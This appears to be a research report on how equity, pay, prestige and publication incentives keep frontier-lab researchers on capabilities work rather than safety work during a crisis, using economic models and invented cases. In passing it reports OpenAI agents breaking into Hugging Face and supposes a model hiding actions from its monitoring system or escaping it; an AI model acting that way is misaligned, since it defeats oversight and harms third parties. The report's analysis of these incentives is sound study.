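# Incentives that keep frontier lab researchers on capabilities work in a crisis

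## The choice a capabilities researcher faces in a crisis

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Most of their researchers do capabilities work, which is research and engineering meant to make models more able, faster or cheaper. Far fewer do safety work, which is meant to make models behave as intended and to limit the harm they can do. Redeployment means moving existing staff from capabilities work to safety work, by request or by order. A lab might want to redeploy many of its researchers if advanced AI became visibly dangerous.

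Whether redeployment would happen depends partly on the researchers. They hold shares that gain value when the company's products succeed, they have built their reputations on capabilities results, and many of them like the problems they work on. Rival firms would gladly hire them, and managers may worry that anyone they reassign will quit.

The pool of safety staff is small to begin with. On the rough estimate of Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the people whose job is to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Labs have tried to enlarge their safety teams since then, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), but recruiting from outside takes time, and the people who already know how to train a lab's largest models are mostly on its capabilities teams. Research of any kind is also a modest part of what labs hire for. Denain and Hutcheson (2026),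 in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, against 31% and 28% for sales and related jobs. (Open roles show whom a company wants to add, as they caution, and say little about whom it already employs.)

### What the two kinds of work involve

A lab first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text. It then relies heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. Along the way, staff run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. All of this depends on infrastructure, the software and computer clusters that keep training going.

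Job advertisements give a fair idea of what capabilities researchers do each day. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), a capabilities role, involves designing coding tasks for the model to practise on, writing the programs that check and score its answers, running training experiments on frontier models, and finding out why a model does or doesn't improve at some class of problem. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* is a job on the team that decides which additions go into the final RL run for the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) and then monitors that run.

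Safety researchers do work that looks superficially similar to capabilities work. The projects in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) include training models to subvert the company's own safety techniques, to see how well the techniques hold up, and building tools to measure jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards. They also include running RL experiments with several models at once to test "debate", in which models argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes building systems that monitor agents and writing evaluations for covert actions and scheming, on projects of three to six months.

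Capabilities and safety researchers spend much of the day doing the same work. They write Python, train models on a cluster and chart the results. A capabilities researcher uses the results to work out how to raise the model's score, while a safety researcher wants to know whether the model got that score without exploiting flaws in the test, and how it would behave when it isn't being scored.

The skills overlap most in RL. OpenAI looks for experience with RL and post-training (the training that follows the text-prediction stage) in candidates for its oversight job. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* describes a role that advances both the capabilities and the safety of its models. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* similarly pairs capabilities with alignment, the part of safety work concerned with making models behave as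 intended. These descriptions may slightly overstate the overlap, since a lab recruiting idealistic people has reason to describe a capabilities job as a safety job too. Evaluation more clearly serves both purposes. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* belongs to the team that trains the agents OpenAI sells, and a test of whether an agent can finish a long task unaided is useful both to the people improving the agent and to the people deciding whether it is dangerous.

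Better evidence of overlap comes from what OpenAI had to build in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company isolated the environments where models run code, extended monitoring to all tool-using RL training of its stronger models, and changed the reward models (which score behaviour during training) to catch unsafe conduct. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. The engineers who built the RL pipeline are well placed to do these safety tasks, because the work is inside that pipeline.

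Researchers disagree about where capabilities work ends and safety work begins. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides research into three kinds. "Capabilities" makes models better at any sort of task, "alignment capabilities" develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" checks whether those methods work. The second kind includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. RLHF made models more commercially valuable, and safety researchers have argued about whether it was really safety research. Anthropic thinks it was. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) sets a stricter test, counting work as a contribution to safety if it improves safety relative to general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that people tend to label research as safety-relevant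 merely because a safety team released it, and recommends that new safety evaluations report how closely their scores track general capability.

A new job title is weak evidence that a redeployed researcher's work has changed. A lab could move fifty people from coding RL to "alignment" and have them do nearly the same thing. Reporting lines are also weak evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, as The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported. Chief Research Officer Mark Chen argued that this gives safety an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. A single reporting line probably makes it easier to move researchers into safety, and just as easy to move them back when the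 pressure drops.

### Stay, move or leave

A capabilities researcher in a crisis can stay on capabilities work, move to safety work, or leave the company. A request to move to safety work leaves all three options open, but an order leaves only the last two.

The consequences of leaving depend on where the researcher goes. A researcher who joins a rival keeps a similar salary and reputation, and the industry loses no capabilities labour. Safety staff also move to rivals. The Next Web noted that Lilian Weng, who once ran safety systems at OpenAI, went on to join Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. A researcher who leaves the field gives up most of the pay and standing, and takes labour out of capabilities research, at least until the lab hires a replacement.

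### A simple decision rule

One can write the researcher's choice as a sum, with staying put as the zero point:

Gain from moving to safety = change in pay and equity + change in standing + change in enjoyment of the work + change in the good the researcher expects to do − cost of retraining

The researcher measures each term on a common scale, such as the amount of money they would accept in exchange for it, over a fixed period such as two years. They can calculate similar totals for joining a rival and for leaving the field, replacing the cost of retraining with the cost of changing employer or career. If every total is below zero, the researcher stays. Otherwise, they choose the option with the largest total.

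Pay is the easiest part of the choice to quantify, though the gap between capabilities and safety salaries varies by company. Anthropic advertised $500,000 to $850,000 for its coding RL role and $350,000 to $500,000 for its alignment role. OpenAI's ranges nearly coincide, at $295,000 to $445,000 for its RL and reasoning role and $250,000 to $445,000 for alignment oversight. These salaries are for new hires and exclude equity, and a lab could let a researcher it moved to safety work keep their old salary. Switching might therefore cost a researcher nothing, or several hundred thousand dollars a year.

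The term for expected good is harder to estimate, and it can be negative. A researcher who thinks stronger models will soon cure diseases may believe that moving to safety work would leave the world worse off. Another may think the models are dangerous but expect a colleague to take over any abandoned project within a week. Stopping capabilities work would then achieve almost nothing, and only the value of the new safety work would count. The term therefore depends partly on what the researcher believes other people will do.

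Nobody adds up these numbers explicitly. The rule is useful mainly because it separates problems that a lab would have to fix in different ways. A bonus can fix the pay term but will do little for someone who finds safety research dull. The next sections cover equity, standing, and enjoyment together with the cost of retraining. The report then covers offers from rivals, which set the value of leaving, and the lab's fear of resignations. The later sections explain how a crisis changes the terms, including the good a researcher expects to do.

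### What the lab wants

The rule describes one researcher's choice, but the lab has its own incentives. Suppose a hundred researchers would each accept a move to safety if asked, but their managers can't tell and think each has a one in ten chance of quitting. The managers then expect to lose ten people, which may be too many for a company that depends on a few scarce specialists. So they never ask, and all hundred stay on capabilities work.

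Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that competition for scarce talent in 2025 drove pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them enormous leverage over their employers. That leverage can also favour safety work. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety if they want to keep their best people, and where that is true, a lab that refuses to redeploy anyone also risks resignations. A 2026 forum post, *AI safety has 12 months left*, points out that a threat to leave works only while departures cause a problem the lab can't solve some other way. As AI systems take over more of the research, labs have less reason to fear losing people, and staff have less power to push for safety.

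Conversely, a researcher may want to move while the lab, with a product to ship and competitors close behind, prefers to keep them where they are.

### Kinds of crisis

A visible crisis is a danger or harmful event that lab staff can see evidence of, whether or not they agree on what it means. It becomes an acknowledged crisis when staff, managers and rival firms openly accept it as one, and each knows that the others do (game theorists call this common knowledge). A visible crisis can stay unacknowledged for a long time. Even if everyone has read the same alarming test results, each person may assume that their colleagues dismiss the results as a fluke.

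Crises also differ in scope. A crisis may concern one lab, say because of a flaw in a training method that nobody else uses, or the whole industry, because every lab's models show the same problem. Events can also start at one company and spread, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and, that same month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter on the pace of AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. This came close to open acknowledgement across rival firms, but the signatories requested government support for tools to slow automated AI development, which is less than a promise to change jobs.

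An invented case shows why the distinctions matter. Ines designs coding tasks for RL at Lab A. In the first version, internal logs contain signs that the newest model hides some of its actions from the monitoring system. Her colleagues have seen the logs, and a few call the behavior a bug. Management says nothing, and training continues. Ines stays in her job. Her peers would see a move to safety as a step down, and if she left, somebody else would soon take over her coding tasks.

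In the second version, everyone, including rival labs, openly accepts that Lab A's model is dangerous and that the cause is a method only Lab A uses. Lab A freezes her project. Safety work is now more attractive to her than sitting idle, but the rivals are carrying on as before, and she accepts an offer from one of them to do the same kind of job at higher pay.

In the third version, every lab finds the same behaviour in its own models and admits it. The rival labs freeze their projects too, so Ines would gain little by joining one. Respected colleagues are moving to safety work, and all the labs would use any method that worked, so she moves as well.

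The table illustrates her reasoning with invented figures, in thousands of dollars over two years. Leaving the field ranks last in all three versions because she would lose most of her pay.

| | Visible crisis at Lab A | Acknowledged crisis at Lab A only | Acknowledged crisis across the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and equity | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Standing | −100 | +50 | +150 |
| Enjoyment | −50 | 0 | 0 |
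| Expected good | +200 | +250 | +350 |
| Retraining | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Gain from moving to safety | −200 | +50 | +250 |
| Gain from joining a rival | −50 | +300 | −100 |
| Choice | Stay | Join the rival | Move to safety |

If Lab A promised to make up her lost pay and equity, the gain from moving would rise by 200 in every column. In the first crisis the gain would then be zero, leaving her undecided between staying and moving. In the second it would be 250, still less than the 300 the rival's offer is worth.

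## Equity tied to the company's product success

In the table above, moving to safety work costs Ines $200,000 in pay and equity over two years. She would normally keep every share she already holds when she changes team, because her agreement for them is with the company. Any loss of equity would come mostly from future shares, which are up to managers who may prefer to reward the people who build products.

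### From grant to cash

Employee equity starts with a grant, which promises shares on certain conditions. Large technology companies mostly grant restricted stock units, each of which becomes a share once the employee has stayed for a set time. Private companies often add a second condition, such as a stock market listing. A stock option, an older kind of grant, gives the employee the right to buy a share at a fixed price. It pays only if the share price rises above that level, so its value swings more than a share's does.

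Vesting is the schedule on which an employee comes to own granted shares. Suppose a lab grants a new researcher shares worth $4 million, which vest evenly over four years with a one-year "cliff". A researcher who leaves in month eleven gets nothing. One who stays until month twelve receives a quarter of the shares, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. If the share price triples during the first year, the unvested shares, worth $3 million at the original price, are then worth $9 million. The researcher would lose all of them by resigning but none by moving to another team at the lab.

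OpenAI no longer has a vesting cliff, the minimum time employees must work before any of their equity vests. It shortened the wait from the industry's usual 12 months to six in April 2025, and that December told staff it would drop the requirement, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff the company wanted to encourage new employees to take risks. Without a cliff, a recent hire who dislikes a reassignment can leave with at least some shares.

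After the first grant, companies usually give employees more equity, often once a year and in amounts that depend on how their manager rates their work. A lab could use these later grants to pay capabilities researchers more than safety researchers without changing anyone's salary.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs arrange tender offers, in which investors buy shares from employees at an agreed price. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares in one such offer, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. That was about two-thirds of the $10.3 billion maximum OpenAI had authorised. Another employee sale followed in August 2026.

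A listing eventually lets employees sell to anyone, after a lock-up period during which insiders may not sell. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an offering price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026). According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), staff, former staff, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million more on the first trading day. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offering price.

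The remaining shares can be sold in stages. MarketWatch listed releases of 303 million to 353 million shares on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, then a release of 1.7 billion after the company publishes its annual results. Those totals include outside investors' shares. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have to wait longer. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The seven founders may have to wait a year.

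The table compares what usually happens to a researcher's equity when they change team with what happens when they resign.

| | Moving to safety work | Resigning |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | Researcher keeps them | Researcher normally keeps them |
| Unvested shares | Continue to vest | Researcher loses them |
| Later grants | May shrink, if managers favour capabilities teams | Stop, though a new employer may offer its own |
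| Tender offers | Same access as before | Company decides whether former staff may sell |
| Lock-up | No change | No change |

### How much money is involved

Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people. The next-highest average among major technology startups was Google's before it went public in the early 2000s, at about $250,000 adjusted for inflation. OpenAI's stock pay was about 46% of its revenue.

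The $1.5 million figure originally comes from the Wall Street Journal. The Journal also broke the story about the vesting cliff and reported that OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay in 2025. The two figures are consistent (4,000 people at $1.5 million each comes to $6 billion), but they come from the same source, so one doesn't confirm the other. The average is also a poor guide to what a typical employee receives, since a few enormous grants can raise it substantially.

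Anthropic employees' shareholdings are harder to estimate. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) reports that about half the staff take part in a programme for donating shares, and cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock. If every pledge came from that half of the current workforce, the average would be nearly $9 million per person in pledged shares alone. But some of the total may come from former staff and most of it probably comes from early employees, so the typical pledge is likely much smaller.

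Whatever the typical holding is, its value has grown quickly. In *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued the founders' 1.69 billion shares at $99.3 billion, using the price from the latest private funding round. That is about $59 a share, and the offering price of $83 was roughly 41% higher. Revenue growth explains some of the rise, as Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

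### One transfer and a company-wide slowdown

Even a large equity stake may give a researcher little financial reason to stay on capabilities work if he would be the only one to move. Suppose a researcher, Marek, has $10 million of shares in his lab. If only he moves to safety work, and his absence cuts the company's value by 0.01%, he loses $1,000. If the lab moves most of its researchers, and the resulting product delays and lost customers cut the share price by 20%, he loses $2 million.

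Even 0.01% is probably too high an estimate of how much one person's change of team would reduce the company's value, since 0.01% of $1.5 trillion is $150 million. Ordinary trading would affect the value of Marek's stock far more. According to Canelakes's figures, Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $87.64 two sessions later, so anyone with $10 million of stock at the first close had lost about $980,000 by the third.

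The $2 million loss could be the sum of 2,000 transfers, each of which lowers the share price by 0.01% of its original value. Marek bears only a tiny part of the cost of his own transfer, but he loses a lot if everybody transfers. His shares therefore give him little reason to refuse a move to safety work, but good reason to oppose a plan that moves all his colleagues too.

That opposition matters more if staff have a formal say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before listing, describes a special class of shares for employees other than the founders, which carry votes on a few limited matters but no right to money. The filing also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the arrangements as letting the founders and employees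 together overrule the trust. If so, people with a great deal of money in the company could override trustees chosen partly for their financial independence. Employees couldn't do this without the founders, though, and may well vote on grounds other than money.

A researcher who moves to safety work can lose much more money if the lab gives safety researchers smaller new grants. Suppose Marek's lab gives capabilities researchers $1 million of new shares a year and safety researchers $600,000. Two years on safety work would then cost him $800,000, or 800 times the loss from his own effect on the share price. The labs don't publish grants by team, so it is hard to know how common such gaps are.

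Equity may bias everyone at a lab somewhat towards optimism. Someone whose savings are nearly all in one company could plausibly come to see its products as good for the world and find reasons to dismiss evidence that they are dangerous. But this doesn't necessarily keep a particular person on capabilities work, since safety researchers at the same lab hold the same shares and many of them spend their days looking for that evidence.

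### Research on employee stock

Economists have long puzzled over why companies give stock to ordinary employees, since one person can do little to change the share price. In *Why do some firms give stock options to all employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2005) tested whether companies do this to motivate people, to attract those who are optimistic about the company, or to keep staff from leaving. They used three sources of data on option grants to middle managers, calculated how large grants should be under each explanation, and compared the kinds of companies that made grants.

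The study rejected the explanation that companies grant options to motivate effort. Options are an expensive way to do that, because an employee captures only a sliver of any value they add and carries the risk that the shares fall for unrelated reasons. The data were consistent with companies using options to attract optimists and keep staff. This supports the view that Marek's shares tie him to his employer much more than to his tasks. It also suggests a problem for redeployment, because a lab that pays heavily in stock may attract people who are already unusually confident in its products, and changing their pay would not alter that.

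The study is limited as evidence about frontier labs because it covered options, mostly during or near the dot-com boom, and managers whose grants were tiny by frontier-lab standards. It also compared companies with one another, and companies that grant options differ in many other ways.

There is better evidence on whether equity keeps employees from leaving. *The option to quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) tracks staff turnover at companies after they made large option grants to broad groups of employees. Turnover fell at first, then rose in the third year by about as much as it had fallen in total, which suggests that the grants mostly delayed departures. The study used unexpected changes in the value of unvested options to separate their effect from other reasons for staying. If frontier labs resemble those companies, equity gives researchers the most reason to stay just after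 a large grant or a jump in the share price, and less as their shares vest.

Equity may have a larger effect on whether employees speak up. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that US companies accused of misstating their accounts granted more options to ordinary employees during the years of misreporting than comparable companies did. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation, probably because exposing false accounts lowers the share price and with it the value of the employee's own options.

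Marek's example helps explain why equity could discourage people from speaking out without keeping them on a particular team. His transfer would barely move the share price, but a disclosure from him might. If he revealed that a model had escaped its monitoring and the shares fell 10%, he would lose $1 million.

The whistleblowing study can't establish that options kept employees silent, since managers at companies with something to hide may have discouraged reports in other ways. It covers only companies whose misreporting was eventually discovered. And accounting fraud is a poor analogy for dangerous AI, which may endanger the employee too.

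### The 2024 exit agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's exit agreements showed more directly that equity can discourage criticism. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, which then consisted of "profit participation units", rights to a portion of OpenAI's profits.

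Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned the month before, refused. He said the equity at risk made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that its exit documents contained a provision for doing so, said he had not known about it, and called it embarrassing. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or keep them out of tender offers.

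Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. CNBC reported in June that OpenAI had also changed its tender offer rules to let former employees sell as much as current ones. In earlier sales, former staff could sell up to $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million.

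The agreements made it costly to leave and then speak freely, though they did not penalise a move from capabilities work to safety work. This matters in a crisis because researchers who want a lab to redeploy its staff may have no stronger way to press for it than resigning publicly. OpenAI withdrew the threat, but a private company still controls who can sell in its tender offers, and an employee who remembers 2024 may not entirely trust a promise about equity. A stock market listing removes much of that control, because former employees can sell vested shares through any broker once the lock-up ends.

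### What a crisis does to the shares

A visible crisis could lower or raise a lab's share price, and either change would affect the incentives of the people who hold its shares.

A fall in the share price weakens a researcher's financial tie to the company. Marek has less to lose by resigning if his unvested shares have halved in value, and any stock options he holds aren't worth exercising while the share price is below their exercise price. Whether he could do better at a rival lab depends on how far the crisis spreads. Oyer (2004), in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, argued that stock pay helps companies keep staff because its value tends to rise and fall with the offers those staff could get elsewhere. An industry-wide crisis fits that pattern, since rival labs' shares would fall too. If the crisis affects only one lab, its shares fall while rivals' shares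 hold steady or rise, so its equity does less to keep the people it may want to redeploy.

Equity can also give staff a financial reason to support moving researchers to safety work. Suppose Marek has $10 million of shares and thinks there is a 30% chance that an accident or a government order will make them worthless if the lab carries on as before. Carrying on is then worth $7 million to him on average. Moving most researchers to safety work would cut the shares' value to $8 million, but he thinks it would also lower the chance of losing everything to 5%. The move is therefore worth $7.6 million to him on average, so he would support it for the money alone. If he put the original chance at 15%, carrying on would be worth $8.5 million and he would oppose the move.

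An acknowledged crisis probably raises staff's estimates of how much their equity would lose if the company's models caused harm, because they can no longer tell themselves that regulators and customers won't notice. But these estimates include only harm that lowers the company's value. For example, a lab whose models help someone attack a hospital might pay a fine, and its shares might recover in a month.

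Equity is a harder problem when a crisis raises the share price. Evidence that a model is dangerous is often evidence that it is very capable, and investors pay for capability. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's S-1 places AI that improves AI at the core of the company's business plan and includes a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. An employee who believes this may expect a larger reward for winning as the danger becomes more obvious. Redeployment would then look like giving up the race near the finish, especially if other labs kept going.

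Recent share prices loosely fit this worry. Four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic still listed at well above its last private price. Investors may have expected Anthropic to gain from a rival's trouble, or they may have ignored the incident and looked at revenue. In either case, the leading labs' shares remained very valuable despite a very public failure of AI safety.

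If a crisis came in January 2027, the lock-up would prevent many Anthropic employees from selling most of their shares, which would give them a strong financial reason to resist any announcement that might alarm investors. That reason would largely disappear once they could sell and put the money elsewhere.

US law can have a similar effect after the lock-up. Employees cannot legally trade on important information that the public lacks, so a researcher who has seen frightening internal test results may have to keep shares they have reason to think are overpriced until the lab discloses those results. The researcher can then sell, but the price has probably already reacted.

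Some employees will sell their shares as soon as they can. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* pointed to the chipmaker Cerebras, whose shares fell sharply in the six months after it listed, hurting employees who had kept theirs. Anthropic staff who sell early will have less money tied to the share price when a crisis comes.

Researchers who have cashed out will also have money in the bank, which makes any choice easier to afford, including resignation. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew, using swings in the Nasdaq index to separate the effect of listing from other differences. Skilled inventors left the newly listed companies, and the quality of the patents produced by those who remained declined. Cashing out is one possible reason, but duller work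 at a listed company is another, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of money.

Pay and equity matter less to a researcher who already has several million dollars in cash, and other motives matter more. Researchers who stayed on capabilities work mainly for the money may now move to safety or retire, while those who stayed because they love the work can afford to keep doing it whatever the lab offers them to move.

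### Guaranteed grants and charitable pledges

The simplest offset is to guarantee anyone who moves to safety work the same later grants as their former teammates. This would cost the lab $400,000 a year in Marek's case, and $160 million over two years for 200 researchers at the same rate. Anthropic could afford this, since Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand before its listing.

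Researchers may be reluctant to leave capabilities work in a crisis because they don't trust promises about their future equity. Managers decide later grants at their own discretion, so a researcher who moves in a hurry has only their word that they will remember the promise two years later. A written formula for these grants would help, ideally adopted before any crisis, because a new scheme announced during one could look like a bribe or a sign of panic.

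A guarantee of this kind would not protect Marek from losing $2 million if company-wide redeployment lowers the share price. The lab could promise extra shares or cash to make up for such a fall, but it would have to pay everyone at once, just when it was earning less. If employees together held $100 billion of stock, covering a 20% drop would cost $20 billion. Letting staff sell more of their shares in calm times is cheaper and leaves them with less to protect later, but it also gives them the means to quit.

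Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which should reduce what they personally stand to lose from a slowdown. But Canelakes noted that the company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could change course. The founders would keep control if they gave the shares away. Sataua explained that each can part with up to 98% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing and still help decide how the founders' controlling share votes. A founder who did so could order a redeployment at little personal expense.

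Employees who pledge shares to charity give up some personal wealth but may still care about the share price. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. Someone who pledges $1 million at the higher rate directs $4 million to charity, so a 20% fall in the share price would cost their chosen causes $800,000. The company has put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a set baseline.

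Canelakes valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares at about $144 billion in late November. A 20% fall would reduce that by roughly $29 billion. An employee who hopes to spend their part on malaria nets, or on safety research outside the labs, could oppose a slowdown even if they want none of the money for themselves.

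## Prestige, promotion and publication

A researcher who has sold enough shares to stop worrying about money may still care a great deal about what other researchers think of their work. Moving to safety work lowers Ines's standing while her colleagues dismiss the danger, but raises it once the whole industry accepts that the danger is real. Standing also affects income, because it helps researchers win promotions, larger share grants and offers from other employers.

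### How researchers earn standing

Much of a lab researcher's standing comes from model releases. Colleagues know who ran the training and whose method made the new model better, and managers remember it at promotion reviews. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that produce a score, make it easy to assign credit. If training on Ines's coding tasks raises a model's score from 60% to 70%, she can cite the gain when asking for a promotion, and researchers at rival labs will know what it means.

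Publishing papers builds a researcher's reputation outside the company. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. More than 2 million researchers have used it, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Few researchers can expect that kind of success, but even an ordinary paper lets people outside the company judge a researcher's work directly.

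Researchers also compete for compute, the chips and machine time used to run experiments. A team with a large allocation can run the experiments that lead to the next release or paper, so early success tends to bring more success. Allocations also show everyone at the lab which projects management cares about.

If Ines moved to a safety team, she would keep some of this standing, such as her reputation as a good engineer. But she might get no credit for a model her old team released after she left, and her new colleagues may not care much about coding scores.

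### The multitask model

Economists have a standard account of how rewards can draw people away from important work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from an employee but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores, so the teachers spend more time on the basic skills it tests and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which it doesn't test. A flat salary may then be better for the pupils, even if the test measures basic skills accurately.

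Suppose an employee divides their time between two equally tiring tasks and works on each until the reward for another hour is no longer worth the effort. If the employer pays $50 for each extra hour on the first task but can't observe the second, the employee spends every hour on the first. The employer can't reward the second task, so it can get effort on both only by cutting the extra pay for the first to zero. The employee still works because, in this model, people enjoy work up to a point and, within that limit, will divide their time as the employer asks.

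If hours on the two tasks are only partly interchangeable, the best reward for the measured task can be above zero. For an employee who doesn't mind risk, it is:

Best reward for an hour on task 1 = value of that hour to the employer − (value of an hour on task 2 × hours of task 2 the employee gives up for each extra hour on task 1)

The full version also allows for risk:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

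Here α₁ is the reward, and B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how much an extra hour on a task adds to the strain of the next hour on the same task, and C₁₂ measures how much it adds to the strain of an hour on the other task. The employee's dislike of risk is r, and σ₁² is the amount of random error in the measurement. A larger r or σ₁² lowers the reward, because an employee paid on a noisy measure faces swings in income unrelated to their work.

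Suppose an extra hour spent raising benchmark scores is worth $1,000 to a lab, an extra hour of safety work is worth $800, and each extra hour on benchmarks takes half an hour from safety. Ignoring risk, the lab should reward benchmark work at $600 an hour. If a crisis raises the value of safety work to $2,000 an hour, the best reward for benchmark work falls to zero, even though the lab is no better at measuring safety than before. If the value rises further, the best reward is negative, so the lab should discourage benchmark work.

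The employer can also restrict a competing activity instead of changing pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that such limits are most useful when the employer can't measure the work it wants. A lab that can't tell which of its safety researchers are doing well could still freeze a coding project that keeps people away from safety work.

They also suggest dividing the tasks between people. In the model, the employer does best by giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another the hard-to-measure tasks, with weaker rewards, even if the two are equally able. For a lab, this result favours a separate safety team with no benchmark targets.

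A higher fixed salary can make up for the weaker rewards in the safety job, but ambitious people may still see the safety job as the lesser one. If redeployed, they would leave a position where good work is easy to prove and take one where proving it is harder.

### Benchmark gains and safety results

The model fits part of a lab researcher's situation well. Coding scores are available soon after a training run, and everyone agrees that higher is better. Safety results often concern things that didn't happen. If a monitoring system raises no alarms for a month, the AI may have behaved well, or the system may have missed its misbehavior. A researcher who shows that a promising safety technique fails has helped the lab greatly, but may struggle to explain this to a promotion panel that wants to see improvements.

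The contrast is weaker in practice than in the model. Safety researchers can count how many jailbreak attempts succeed, while an engineer who keeps a training cluster running may have no score. Scores can also mislead in both capabilities and safety work. A team can raise a benchmark score by training an AI system on very similar tasks, and a safety score may rise only because the system has become more capable, a concern raised in the *Safetywashing* paper.

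Most researchers also have one job at a time, so Ines doesn't choose each morning between coding tasks and safety research. The model better fits her manager, who has to divide people and compute between projects. It also fits people in mixed roles, such as those who build evaluations for both purposes.

For some researchers, capabilities and safety work may help each other. An engineer who improves RL training learns how AI models exploit flaws in their tasks, which makes it easier to build a monitor later. In the incentive model, an employer should reward the measured task more strongly when effort on it makes the other task easier, so generous rewards for capabilities work needn't always harm safety.

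A more serious problem is that the lab doesn't control all the rewards. It can change its bonuses, but researchers elsewhere will still admire a benchmark record. The model also assumes that the employer knows how much it values each task. A lab that is behind schedule on a product may underestimate the value of safety work until something goes wrong.

### Lower pay for the freedom to publish

There is some evidence that scientists will give up money for part of this standing. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied job offers to postdoctoral biologists. Many had several offers, so Stern could compare the salaries different employers offered the same person. Employers that gave researchers more freedom to take part in open science, including by publishing, offered lower salaries. The result held when Stern looked only at jobs outside universities.

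The result depended heavily on comparing offers made to the same person. In an invented example, Anna, a very strong biologist, gets one offer of $110,000 from a company that forbids publishing and two, of $100,000 and $95,000, from companies that allow it. Ben, who is less accomplished, gets offers of $80,000 and $75,000 without publishing and one of $70,000 with it. The average offer is about $88,300 both with and without publishing, so publishing seems to cost nothing. But Anna would lose at least $10,000 by choosing a job that lets her publish, and Ben at least $5,000. The averages hide this because the stronger candidate gets more of the offers that allow publishing.

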